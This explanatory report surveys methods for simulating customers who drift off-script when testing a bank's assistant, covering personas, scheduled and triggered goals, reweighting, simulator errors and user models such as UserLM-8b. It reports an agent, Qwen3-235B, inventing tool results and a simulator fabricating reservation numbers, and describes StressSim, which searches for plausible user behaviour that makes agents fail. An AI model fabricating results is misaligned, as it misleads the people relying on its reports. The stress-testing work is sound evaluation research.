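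To find attributes specific to each task, the researchers repeatedly showed GPT-4o real conversations beside simulated ones and asked how they differed. The profiles therefore focus on what a prompted simulator tends to get wrong.

A simulator with a profile then talked to the same assistants, and a language model rated them. The researchers sorted the ratings into 27 groups per task, by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and compared the ranking of the groups with the ranking from human ratings. Adding profiles raised Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. Interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, while document writing benefited from the full profile.

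RealSim, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, suggests the opposite on some measures. They ran three models with the generic persona and again with one written for the scenario, then compared both sets of conversations with real ones. In the table, a distance of zero would mean that simulated and real users had the same distribution. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation.

| Simulator | Persona | Self-disclosure distance | Words per conversation | Emotion distance | Turn-count distance |
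|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Generic | 49.6 | 418 | 18.8 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Scenario-specific | 77.7 | 524 | 18.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | Generic | 58.0 | 659 | 5.2 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.2 | Scenario-specific | 91.5 | 2,102 | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3 | Generic | 57.9 | 309 | 11.9 | 2.69 |
| Gemma 3 | Scenario-specific | 89.0 | 412 | 10.3 | 1.78 |

Scenario-specific personas made the number of turns more realistic for all three models, but made self-disclosure much less realistic. With these personas, GPT-5.2 averaged 7.01 turns, the same as real users, but wrote about 300 words per turn, compared with about 21 for real users.

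### Why a richer persona can help one measure and hurt another

Much of the difference probably comes from what the personas describe. SimulatorArena's profiles include a lot of detail about how someone writes, including how little they write, while RealSim's personas describe who someone is. A model told it is a newly diagnosed diabetic tends to mention the diagnosis, and may also invent a doctor and a worried wife. The most successful instructions in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* were also about how the user communicates, such as leaving the order number out of the opening message.

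The two studies also measure different things. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the assistants. If three assistants get ratings of 5, 6 and 8 from people, and 8.5, 8.8 and 9 in simulated conversations, the correlation is 1, even though the simulated users are much easier to please. A simulator can therefore rank assistants well while disclosing far too much, provided it does so with every assistant.

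Similarly, better results on personality tests don't establish how a persona will behave in a chat. *DeepPersona* (2025) reports that its more detailed personas reduced the deviation from real Big Five personality scores by 17% compared with other simulated citizens, and *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* argues generally for more detailed profiles. But everyone who takes a questionnaire answers the same questions, while a card customer in a chat has to decide what to bring up, including whether to mention her husband.

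Simulators can also follow a persona too closely. *Controllable User Simulation* extracted profiles of traits such as familiarity with computers from real WildChat conversations. A judging model scored how well each conversation matched its profile. The real users, who were less consistent than their profiles, scored 0.72, while prompted simulators playing them scored 0.90. In SimulatorArena, simulators had the opposite problem with very long profiles, fulfilling fewer interaction-style attributes as the profile grew.

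For off-script testing, this can distort the rates the bank wants to reproduce. Suppose 30 customers in 1,000 have recently lost a partner and half of them mention it. If the bank includes the bereavement in 30 personas and the simulator mentions it every time, the simulated set will contain twice as many disclosures as the log. It is better to make the disclosure part of the goal, so that the tester decides how often it happens, and to limit the persona mostly to manner and the few facts the conversation needs.

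### Profiles that give away the ending

Profiles extracted from finished conversations are also flawed because they partly reflect the old assistant's behavior. *Controllable User Simulation* cites SimulatorArena as one example of this practice. A student whom GPT-4o graded as struggling with a concept may have struggled because the tutor explained it badly, but a simulated student with that profile will struggle even with a better tutor.

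The paper gives the example of a shopping assistant that recommends one of two products. One sells 80% of the time when recommended, and the other 20%. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained with the label "bought" or "did not buy", and given those labels in the old proportions, will produce purchases half the time. If a new assistant always recommends the better-selling product, 80% of real conversations will end in a purchase, but the simulation will still show 50%.

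The paper's simplest remedy is to use only what was true before the conversation started. The paper also suggests adding rules for how the user reacts. A bank customer described as "gets fed up and asks for a human" will get fed up with any assistant, whereas one who "loses patience after two unhelpful replies" may stay with a better assistant. *TRACER* shows the model that writes its profiles only the early part of the dialogue and hides the final outcome. Even that part may include the old assistant's replies, so it is safer to infer traits from the customer's first message.

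An off-script goal should also include a need the customer already has and a condition for raising it. For example, a simulated customer might already need a car but ask for a loan only if the assistant offers further help. A new version of the assistant that ends conversations more abruptly should then get fewer loan requests, as it probably would from real customers.

### Generators built for coverage

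When a log yields too few personas, a model can generate more. According to *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), simply asking for a diverse set doesn't work very well, because the results cluster around stereotyped and agreeable people. The paper proposes a program that aims to cover the whole range of people, including rare ones, instead of matching the average.

The program starts from a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a few traits on which they might differ. It first chooses each persona's position on every trait, planning the personas together so that they spread out, and then expands each one into a full description. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program's code to improve it. Each version produces 25 personas, who answer a questionnaire, and the search keeps versions whose personas give more widely spread answers.

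Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 of the resulting personas with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality test. The personas covered 62.9% of the human range, and 98% of them fell within it. A set of personas based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5%. The researchers say that measuring variety in free conversation remains difficult.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* evolves its generator in a similar way but scores finished conversations. It represents each one by 19 features of the user's messages, such as length, pushback and how early the user gives identifying details. Its coverage score is higher when every real user has a similar simulated one and every simulated user has a similar real one. On retail tasks, ten evolved personas scored 0.602, close to the 0.614 for real people. Ten personas from a single prompt scored 0.100, and the simulator without personas scored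 0.046. In 239 chats with 36 people, an agent trained partly on conversations with evolved personas completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for one trained without them.

The method needs real conversations from the same field for comparison, in this case 495 for retail and airline tasks. Scoring conversations is still a more demanding check than comparing persona descriptions, because two very different descriptions can lead to the same conversation. *PersonaEval* (2026) compares descriptions. It selects 50 relevant personas for each application and checks how much the wording of their descriptions varies.

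Neither generator ensures that any simulated user asks for a loan. Both cover people's traits and manner, but the bank also needs coverage of off-script turns. This coverage is the share of real users' off-script turn types that also appear in the simulated set.

### How many conversations a rare kind needs

If a tester draws goals at their real rates, a category with rate p appears at least once in n conversations with probability

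1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Unrelated requests make up 0.5% of the invented log. The chance of getting at least one is 71% in 250 simulated conversations (1 − 0.995²⁵⁰), 95% in 598, and 99% in 1,000. The formula assumes that the simulator always carries out the goal it receives, so the tester will need more conversations if the simulator sometimes fails to carry out its second goal.

Expected coverage is the average of these probabilities over all the categories. With 250 conversations, a request for another bank service is almost certain to appear and a personal disclosure has a 98% chance, so expected coverage of the three categories is 90%. If the tester splits unrelated requests into five categories, each with a rate of 0.1%, each has only a 22% chance of appearing. Expected coverage of the resulting seven categories falls to 44% for the same conversations, so a coverage figure means little without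 the list of categories used to calculate it.

One unrelated request is also not enough to show how well the assistant handles such requests. At the real rate, 1,000 conversations will contain about five of them, and collecting 500 would take about 100,000 conversations.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Simulating rare kinds of conversation more often than they occur, then correcting for this afterwards, takes fewer conversations than simulating them at their real frequency. Suppose the bank runs 500 conversations in each of the four categories, and the assistant fails in 1%, 10%, 20% and 30% of them respectively. These failure rates are invented, but the category shares come from the earlier log table.

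| What the customer does | Share in the log | Simulated conversations | Failures | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in scope | 94.0% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 0.94% |
| Asks for another bank service | 4.0% | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.40% |
| Discloses something personal | 1.5% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.30% |
| Makes an unrelated request | 0.5% | 500 | 150 | 30% | 0.15% |
| All | 100% | 2,000 | 305 | 15.3% | 1.79% |

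The raw average of 15.3% describes a bank where three-quarters of customers go off-script. To estimate the failure rate for the real mix, the tester multiplies each category's failure rate by its share in the log and adds up the results:

F = Σ wₖfₖ

where wₖ is the real share of category k and fₖ is its failure rate in simulation. This gives about 1.8%. The breakdown is also useful in its own right. Drifting customers are 6% of the total but account for nearly half of the expected failures.

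Oversampling makes the results for rare kinds much more precise. With 500 unrelated requests, the standard error of their 30% failure rate is about 2 percentage points. An ordinary sample of 2,000 conversations would contain about ten such requests, and the standard error would be over 14 points. The overall estimate becomes less precise, however, because only a quarter of the conversations now represent the 94% of customers who stay in scope. Its standard error rises from about 0.30 to 0.42 points. A bank that mainly wants the overall rate should run more of the ordinary conversations.

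Errors in the log's shares also affect the overall estimate. Varying only the share of unrelated requests across its interval, 0.2% to 1.2%, moves the estimate between 1.7% and 2.0%.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest the same approach for personas. If a set covers the full range of people, a tester can resample it to match any target population. The tester has to know the target mix, which a bank would again get from its log.

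Reweighting can't help with a category that nobody simulated, because there is no failure rate to multiply. If the bank leaves out unrelated requests and rescales the other shares to add up to 100%, it gets 1.6%, which assumes that the assistant fails the missing customers about as often as it fails the rest. The log gives their share as 0.5%, so the overall rate would be between 1.6%, if the assistant handled all of them correctly, and 2.1%, if it failed every time. If the category is missing from the log as well, the bank can't calculate those limits.

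An unrealistic simulation is harder to notice because it still produces a failure rate. A real widow might mention her husband's death in half a sentence after a question about a PIN, and the assistant might miss it 20% of the time. If simulated widows explain their loss in a full paragraph, the assistant might miss it only 5% of the time. The overall estimate then falls from 1.8% to 1.6%, and running 5,000 more of these conversations would make the wrong figure look more precise. The same mistake matters far more with ordinary customers because they have more weight in the overall estimate. If the assistant fails in 2% of in-scope conversations with terse real customers but 1% of those with chatty simulated ones, the true overall rate is 2.7% instead of 1.8%.

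## Prompting a language model to play a user who drifts

Once the bank has settled a customer's goals and persona, the quickest way to turn them into messages is to prompt a language model to play the customer. Whether and when the simulated customer asks for a loan depends on how the tester words the prompt and on the surrounding program.

### What the simulator reads before each message

The model keeps nothing between turns, so the program sends it everything again each time. For the customer with the late card, that would be:

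- her goal, which is to find out where the card is and then to borrow 4,000 for a car
- her persona, including how she writes and what annoys her
- the facts she knows, such as her date of birth, and those she doesn't, such as the delivery reference
- rules of conduct, such as writing one message at a time and giving details only when the assistant asks
- the conversation so far, with the labels swapped
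- a stopping rule, which tells the model when to output the end marker

The stopping rule can prevent drift by accident. If she is supposed to leave as soon as she knows where the card is, she will go before she asks about the loan.

Unless instructed otherwise, the model will usually keep to its assigned goal, as GPT-4o did in the earlier maths and coding tests. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* describes assistant-trained models as overly cooperative and not very varied when they play users. This is probably because assistant training rewards a model for working out what a prompt asks for and doing it. If the prompt describes a card enquiry, bringing up a loan looks like a failure to follow instructions. The same training probably makes simulated customers politer and wordier than real ones.

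### Telling the simulator to wander

The simplest remedy is a general instruction, such as "you tend to wander off the subject". The model then chooses what to bring up and when. This takes one line, but the tester can't predict what the customer will raise, or whether she will raise anything.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* compared this approach with a simulator that uses extra programs and models to produce awkward behaviour. Both simulators combined two awkward behaviours at a time, and the agent was GPT-4.1-mini. On MultiWOZ, a benchmark of restaurant, hotel, taxi and train bookings, the agent completed 87.6% of tasks when the simulated user was prompted to wander and send incomplete messages, and 76.1% when the fuller simulator produced the same two behaviours. The agent did worse with the fuller simulator in five of the six combinations tested on MultiWOZ.

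A harder user is not necessarily more realistic. Nine annotators also compared pairs of conversations, one from each simulator, and found the fuller simulator's behaviour more realistic about 70% of the time. They had no real customer conversations to compare with either simulator's.

### Scheduling the drift

A schedule fixes the turn at which the customer changes the subject. The tester can write it into the prompt, for example "ask for a loan in your third message", but the model may not keep to it. Kim, Singh and colleagues found a simulator that was supposed to change topic after three agent messages but did so much later.

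It is safer for a program to keep the schedule and give the simulator each instruction only when it is due. The simulator then can't mention the loan early, because it hasn't yet received the instruction about the loan.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used this method to test how agents cope when users revise a task. They represent what the user wants as a set of small goals, G, and change it with three operations:

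- Add(g) puts a new goal into the set.
- Delete(g) removes a goal.
- Replace(g, g′) swaps one goal for another.

Each goal has its own queue of changes, and a separate queue holds decoys, which are plausible requirements that the user will later withdraw. At each turn the simulator picks a change that is possible at that point, writes it as a natural message and advances only that queue. Changes to one goal therefore stay in order but can be interleaved with changes to other goals. The program has the final set of goals, so it can score the agent against them.

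The agents did much worse when users changed their minds. Eight models got full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when a single message contained the final request, but on only 18% to 26% in the conversations with the most changes. A separate comparison suggests that the drop came mostly from the changes rather than the length of the conversation. One agent's average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with extra turns that changed nothing, and 0.469 when the same number of turns included real changes.

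These revisions stay within the original task, so they are not off-script turns. But the bank could use the same queues for off-script goals by scheduling Add(ask for a loan) after the card enquiry. The paper's term "intent drift" also refers to the agent's mistake of acting on an outdated request.

Zhang and colleagues also audited 100 of the simulator's messages from turns with a scheduled change. They report 96% fidelity and 97% coherence, and conclude that invented or contradictory changes are uncommon. With a sample of 100 messages, the true fidelity could plausibly be between about 90% and 98%. Even at 96%, a conversation with ten scheduled changes has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one unfaithful message (1 − 0.96¹⁰), if the errors are independent.

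The study also shows how a simulator can make a test too easy. In one experiment with an agent using live tools, the user's changes lowered the agent's score by 0.103. The drop disappeared when the simulated user restated the final request in full before finishing. A simulated bank customer who ends with "so that's the card to my new address, and a number for loans" would make the assistant's task easier in the same way.

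### Triggers and agendas

A trigger makes the off-script turn depend on what the assistant says. In the earlier example, the customer asks for a loan only after the assistant offers further help. The simulator itself or a second model that reads each reply can judge whether the condition is met, but either can be wrong.

*ARGUS* adapts the older agenda-based design to language models by splitting each turn into two steps. One call to a model updates the stack of goals, and another writes the message. The first call can make only four kinds of change:

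- PUSH puts a new need on top of the stack.
- POP removes the top item once the user has dealt with it.
- MODIFY changes an item when a condition in the instructions applies.
- WAIT leaves the stack as it is.

Suppose the card enquiry is on top and the loan is beneath it. The assistant asks for a date of birth, so the controller pushes "give date of birth" and removes it once the customer answers. When she learns the card will arrive on Thursday, the controller removes the card enquiry and the loan comes to the top. If the assistant says it can't discuss loans, a condition in her goal might change the loan item to "ask who can".

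The stack reduces some simulator errors. On retail tasks, with a language model as judge, 10.6% of ARGUS's simulated users failed to complete their goals, compared with 18.5% for an ordinary prompted simulator. Violations of constraints in the user's instructions fell from 44.8% to 21.7% but remained common.

ARGUS needs goals it can express as structured tasks, and its developers have not tested it on open-ended conversation. A loan request fits easily, but the widow's remark about her husband is harder to place on a stack because it is not obvious when she has dealt with it. A simulated user following an agenda also raises the loan as soon as the card is settled, whether or not the assistant offers more help, unless the tester adds a trigger.

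### One customer with a schedule and with a trigger

For example, the customer whose card is late also wants a loan of 4,000 for a car. In one simulation, the program prompts her to ask for the loan in her third message. In the other, she asks once the assistant has told her when the card will arrive and offered further help.

Both methods produce the same conversation with the bank's current assistant. She opens with "my card still hasnt come". The assistant asks for her date of birth, and she replies "4 march 68". It tells her the card will arrive on Thursday and asks whether she needs anything else. She writes "while im here can I borrow about 4000 for a car".

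Suppose a new version of the assistant also asks for her postcode. The customer on a schedule asks for the loan in her third message instead of answering. The assistant may well ask for her postcode again, and a tester might then count the loan request as ignored. The customer with a trigger gives her postcode, hears about Thursday, and asks for the loan in her fourth message.

A third version ends with "Your card will arrive on Thursday. Goodbye." The customer on a schedule asks for the loan anyway, while the one with a trigger leaves.

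The schedule produces the same number of loan requests for every version of the assistant, so it suits a test of how well each version handles them. The trigger lets the number vary with the assistant's behaviour, so the bank needs it to predict how often customers will ask. The prediction will be accurate only if the trigger matches how real customers behave. If only one in five real customers who need a loan accepts an offer of further help, a simulator that always accepts will produce five times as many requests as real customers would.

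The bank can also combine the two methods by setting an earliest turn for the loan request and delaying the request while a question from the assistant is unanswered. The simulated user then doesn't ignore the postcode question, and almost every conversation still includes a loan request.

### Four kinds of non-collaborative user

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* is the most detailed study of awkward behaviour in prompted simulators. It draws types of difficult customer from marketing research and from studies of how people talk to language models. It leaves out behaviour that can't happen in a chat, such as physical abuse, and excludes toxic content on ethical grounds. It groups the rest into four behaviours.

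Unavailable service covers requests that the agent can't meet. In the marketing literature, such requests come from customers who are unsure what staff can do for them. Given the original goal, GPT-4.1-mini generates three extra requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a hotel room with a garden view. The program adds them to the goal, with a note that the user wants them only if the agent can provide them.

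Tangential talk is based on research on customers who want rapport or constant attention. The program draws a random persona from PersonaHub's collection of a billion, and GPT-4o-mini writes a remark for that persona. The remark is a factual question, a request for an opinion, an opinion or a plain statement. The program then merges the remark with the user's message about the task. If the agent ignores the remark, the simulated user complains.

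The simulated user's impatience is based on studies of how customers react to delays and failures. The user can become impatient when the agent says it has failed, or when the user has supplied everything and the task still isn't done. The user may then insult the agent, threaten it with legal action or bad publicity, or tell it to hurry up. The chance of an outburst rises with each trigger, and after the first one the user stays cynical.

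Incomplete utterances are based on real conversations in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Either a model rewrites the simulated user's message to be very short, using five real fragments as examples, or the program cuts the message off partway, as if the user had pressed "send" too soon. Anything lost in the cut goes back on the list of things the user has to say.

Only the first two can produce off-script turns. The other two concern how users behave while pursuing the same goal, so they belong in a persona. Even requests for unavailable services aren't always off-script, because the study defines them by the agent's tools rather than the operator's instructions. For example, an operator may well have told a hotel assistant what to say about garden views. Another of the study's examples, a shopper who wants financial advice based on past orders, is more clearly off-script.

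### What happened to the agents

The researchers tested five agents on 89 tasks from MultiWOZ and 157 from τ-bench, running each task four times. A task counted as a success if the database ended in the correct state. The first two columns of results below give the success rates of the strongest and weakest agents on MultiWOZ. The last column gives the average relative drop in success rate across all five agents and both benchmarks, calculated from the published rates.

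| User | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Average relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 92.7% | 23.6% | – |
| Unavailable service | 89.3% | 16.9% | 12% |
| Tangential | 89.3% | 9.8% | 29% |
| Impatient | 90.7% | 26.7% | 11% |
| Incomplete utterances | 88.2% | 14.7% | 18% |

When a service was unavailable, several of the five agents repeatedly looked up the same tool documentation. Qwen3-235B instead made up tool results, on average 1.13 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 with collaborative users. With impatient users, all five agents apologised much more, which used up steps without advancing the task.

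Some of the drop in success with tangential users comes from the design of the test. Agents had at most 30 steps, and answering remarks and complaints uses them up. GPT-4.1-nano ran out of steps in 44% of MultiWOZ conversations with tangential users, compared with 15% of those with collaborative users. With a limit of 50 steps, its success rate with tangential users rose from 42% to 56% of its rate with collaborative users, and the same figure for Qwen3-30B rose from 56% to 72%. The simulated users also complain automatically when an assistant ignores their small talk, which many real customers may not mind.

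The researchers removed the agents' option to transfer the user to a person because they considered its use in an earlier experiment excessive. In that experiment, GPT-4.1-mini transferred the user in 17 of 240 conversations with collaborative users, but in 58 with users who wanted unavailable services and 87 with impatient ones. A bank would care about this option because a transfer may be the best response to a widow or an angry customer.

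Training on awkward users helped. A small model trained only on conversations with collaborative users completed 91.6% of tasks for such users, but only 61.2% for users who wanted unavailable services. When the training set included all four behaviours, with no more conversations in total, these figures rose to 93.5% and 85.7%. The test users came from the same simulator as the training users, so this doesn't establish that the model would do better with real people.

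A later test found a different pattern. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* ran its own versions of the four behaviours against three newer agents, on 50 tasks each from MultiWOZ and τ-bench's retail and airline sets. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents completed 55% of tasks for standard users and 54% for tangential users, who made small talk. Requests for unavailable services lowered the average to 41%, mostly because of a large fall on MultiWOZ. The two studies used different agents, different models to play the user and different rules for discarding conversations, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Neither study establishes whether small talk or a loan request would be the bigger problem for a particular bank's assistant.

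Both studies score the final state of the database, so they show whether a tangent distracts an agent from its task but not how well the agent responds to the tangent.

### Keeping a difficult user plausible

A simulator can make any assistant fail by withholding information or talking nonsense, so testers need a way to rule out unreasonable users. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* proposes one for StressSim, a simulator that searches for the user behaviour that a given agent handles worst. One model tracks the user's goals, a second plans the next message, and a third writes it. The search rewrites the planner's instructions over several rounds and keeps the versions that make the agent fail more often, as long as the user stays plausible.

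A conversation must pass six checks, each a yes-or-no judgement by a language model. The user must state, confirm or agree to every piece of information the task needs before the agent supplies it. The user must also sound natural, be consistent, move the conversation forward, avoid too much repetition and really pursue the goal. In symbols,

C = C_info ∧ b_nat ∧ b_cons ∧ b_prog ∧ b_nonrep ∧ b_goal

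where ∧ means "and", so one failure makes the whole conversation invalid. Each candidate set of instructions then gets the score

R = −(share of sub-tasks the agent completed) − β(1 − C)

C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one, and β is a penalty set to 5. Since the first term lies between −1 and 0, an invalid conversation always scores lower than a valid one, however badly the agent does.

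StressSim made agents much less reliable on τ-bench's retail tasks. The chance that Gemini 3.8 Flash would succeed in all four attempts at a task fell from 32% to 10%. The most common tactic, found in nearly half of the MultiWOZ instructions and a third of the τ-bench ones, was to hold back a detail or a later request until a certain point in the conversation. Real customers do this too, but StressSim is designed to find the worst plausible user, so its results can't be used to estimate how common such users are.

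The bank would have to adapt the last check, because a judge who knows only about the card enquiry may decide that a customer who asks for a loan isn't pursuing her goal. The judge needs the full list of goals, including the off-script ones, and any disclosure the tester has planned.

Two people labelled 100 of the conversations to test the judge. On overall validity, the judge's agreement with each person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68 and 0.84, and the two people's agreement with each other was 0.84. The judge did worst on whether the user had supplied all the necessary information, with kappas of 0.34 and 0.74. It tended to reject conversations that the people accepted. In a search for failures, this is safer than accepting invalid conversations, but in a set meant to resemble real customers, it could remove users who explain themselves badly.

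### Catching simulator errors

Simulated users often make errors even when they aren't prompted to drift. Kim, Singh and colleagues (*PIPA*, 2025) read every message that GPT-4o wrote as the user in 50 airline conversations from τ-bench and compared it with the simulator's instructions. The simulator departed from its instructions in 11 of the 50 conversations, or 22%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

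In one conversation, the instructions specified that the user didn't remember the reservation number. The simulator said so at first, but when the agent insisted, it claimed to remember and made up several numbers. In another, the simulator was supposed to add a bag after booking a flight, but it didn't mention the bag when the agent asked whether there was anything else. A simulated bank customer who failed to mention her loan in the same way would look like someone who had only wanted a card.

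Each kind of error needs its own check. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Example with the card customer | Automatic check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | She gives a delivery reference that isn't in her instructions | Compare every number, name and date with her instructions and the earlier messages | An invented reason for wanting a loan |
| Contradiction | She says she has moved house, then that she has always lived there | Have a model compare her messages with each other and with her persona | A condition in her instructions that she should have acted on |
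| Acting as the assistant | She writes "I've ordered your replacement card" | Search for offers of help and claims to have done the bank's work | A long explanation of how activation works |
| Giving up the goal | She thanks the assistant and leaves before it has found the card | Track which goals she has raised and check every ending | A goal that she mentions once and doesn't follow up |

The third error probably owes something to the swapped labels, because the model's usual habits as an assistant may take over.

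*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* uses a program to prevent some simulator errors during the conversation. A tracker lists the pieces of information in the user's goal and ticks off each one as the simulator mentions it. If the simulator tries to end the conversation before mentioning them all, the program adds the missing ones to its message. A second check removes the marker that ends the conversation if the agent still has something to do, as when the simulator approves a booking and leaves in the same message.

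The same tracker also checks finished conversations. It flagged 37 of 1,230 as incomplete, but in 18 of those the user had supplied everything in different words, such as "Wi-Fi" where the goal said "internet". In ten more, mentioning the missing information would have sounded unnatural, such as giving a backup plan for a flight that the agent had already booked. In the last nine, the user had left out background details such as "I'm getting into gaming". The researchers reran all 37 until they passed. Rerunning so few hardly matters, but requiring every simulated user to mention every detail will make them unusually thorough.

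This kind of tracker also detects only missing information, so it will pass a conversation in which the customer supplies everything in her goal and then asks about a mortgage that the goal doesn't mention.

A general judging model can look for unplanned additions, but it will not find them all. Kim and colleagues report that a language model missed many of the errors they found by reading. Other benchmarks judge the simulated user as well as the agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that work with images, uses a "User Judge" to check whether the simulated user behaved coherently. Some of its scenarios deliberately make the user change goals or misdescribe a picture, and a judge that is not told about these instructions will report the planned behaviour as an error.

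### When an error passes for drift

Suppose a simulated customer's only goal is to find her card. The assistant asks for a delivery reference, which she doesn't have, so the simulator invents one. The assistant says it can't find a matching delivery. The simulator then writes "ok can you check my mortgage payment went out instead". The assistant asks again for a valid reference and ignores the mortgage question.

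The customer's instructions don't mention a mortgage, and the conversation went wrong when the simulator made up the reference. A real customer would probably have said that she couldn't find a reference. Anyone who reads only the transcript will record this as an off-script request that the assistant handled badly.

A low error rate is enough to distort the results. Suppose 60 of 1,000 simulated customers have an off-script goal, and the assistant fails 12 of those customers, or 20%. If the simulator adds an unplanned off-script request in 2% of the other 940 conversations, there will be about 19 more off-script conversations. These requests tend to come when a conversation has already gone wrong, so suppose the assistant fails in nine of the 19. The tester counts 79 off-script conversations and 21 failures, and reports a failure rate of 27%.

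The simulator's errors can also make the assistant look better than it is. *ARGUS* reports that simulated users had broken a rule in 48% to 61% of the retail tasks that agents completed with an ordinary prompted simulator or one of four other existing designs, compared with 34% with ARGUS. Users often revealed information too early or gave in when the agent struggled. A simulated customer who drops her loan request at the first sign of trouble likewise hides the assistant's failure.

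The most useful protection is a record of what the tester planned. The program should log the turn and the goal whenever it releases a scheduled goal or a trigger fires. A separate labeller then marks the off-script turns in the transcript without seeing the log. Off-script turns with no log entry are probably errors, and log entries with no matching turn are goals that the simulator failed to pursue. This check would catch the mortgage request even though the message itself is plausible. It can't be used when the simulator is given only a general instruction to wander, because there is no plan to compare the transcript with.

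Discarding the faulty conversations can itself introduce bias. When *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* applied its checks to tangential users on τ-bench's retail tasks, only 50% to 66% of conversations passed at the first attempt, compared with 86% to 96% for standard users. A confusing reply from the assistant can cause both a failed task and a simulator error, so discarding conversations with simulator errors may also remove some of the assistant's worst ones. The bank should count the discarded conversations separately for each version of the assistant and each kind of drift, and have someone read a sample of them. If far more of one version's conversations are discarded than another's, its failure rate among the rest will probably be misleadingly low.

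## Training user models on real conversations

A prompted simulator rarely leaves its assigned goal unless the tester plans for it, and even then its messages tend to read like an assistant's. Fine-tuning on real conversations might help with both problems, because the logs contain customers' own wording and changes of subject. Whether the fine-tuned model changes the subject as customers do depends largely on what information developers give it about each conversation during training.

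### Learning to predict the user

Developers train a user model to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far, whereas they train an assistant to predict the assistant's messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* also gives its model a summary of the user's intent, c, and trains it to raise P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, c), the probability of each real user message, uₜ, given the preceding conversation, Cₜ₋₁, and the summary.

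A conversation with four user messages gives five training examples. For the card customer, the model first predicts "my card still hasnt come" from the intent alone. It then predicts her date of birth after the assistant asks for it, and so on. In the fifth example, it predicts an end marker after the assistant's final reply, which teaches it when people leave.

The researchers trained the paper's main model, UserLM-8b, on WildChat. They started with 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, many of them copies of a few templates, including one that appeared in 81,196 conversations. They then split the remaining 384,336 conversations by user, so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. The 343,951 training conversations gave about 1.05 million examples, and training took 227 hours on four GPUs.

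GPT-4o read each conversation in full and then wrote the intent. The researchers asked it to give only the general aim, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria, and to leave out the details. A tester needs the intent to steer the user model, but a model that gets every detail in advance just copies them out.

The intent makes real messages much easier to predict. The researchers measured this with perplexity,

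exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where the xᵢ are the N tokens, or short pieces of text, that people really wrote. A perplexity of 7 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens each time. On PRISM, a collection of real conversations that played no part in training, UserLM-8b's perplexity was 14.9 without the intent and 7.4 with it. An assistant model of the same size scored 36.3 with the intent.

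UserLM-8b started from a base model, which had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. A version that started from an assistant model wrote less like a person. On a detector of AI-written text, that version's messages had an average score of 57% for being human-written, compared with 80% for the version built on the base model.

### How UserLM-8b performed

The researchers compared UserLM-8b with prompted models on six tests. The figures are percentages, except the F1 score for ending conversations, which combines the share of the model's endings that came in the right place with the share of real endings it found.

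| Test | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words shared with the intent (lower is better) | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real user ended (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Human-written, according to the detector | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 94.0 | Not measured |
| Keeping to the intent | 71.0 | 94.7 | Not measured |

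In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually tried to answer its own question. The smaller GPT-4o mini did this much less often and scored 80.2 on the test, so a more capable assistant doesn't necessarily play the user better.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o is the assistant and attempts the same coding task with two simulated users. When a prompted GPT-4o plays the user, it states the task in simple, direct messages, and the assistant solves it. UserLM-8b also gives correct information but rephrases it less directly, and the assistant fails.

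In 650 conversations about 65 maths and coding tasks, the assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time with the GPT-4o simulator and 57.4% with UserLM-8b. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but most of the difference comes from maths, where success fell from 85% to 46%. UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5% of the information in the maths problems, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, and the assistant needed all the information to solve them. The coding result, a fall from 70% to 63%, is a better guide to the effect of realistic wording because the two simulators revealed similar amounts of information in those tasks.

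### Safeguards needed to run it

UserLM-8b's raw output was not good enough for these conversations, so the researchers added four safeguards:

- They blocked "I", "You" and "Here" as first words, because the model began too many messages with them.
- They blocked the end marker, so the simulated user couldn't leave.
- They discarded messages of more than 25 words, which tended to give away the whole task, and those of fewer than three.
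- They discarded exact repeats of an earlier message or of the intent.

The program generated a new message whenever it discarded one. The researchers attribute the need for filtering to the model's small size and expect a larger model to need less.

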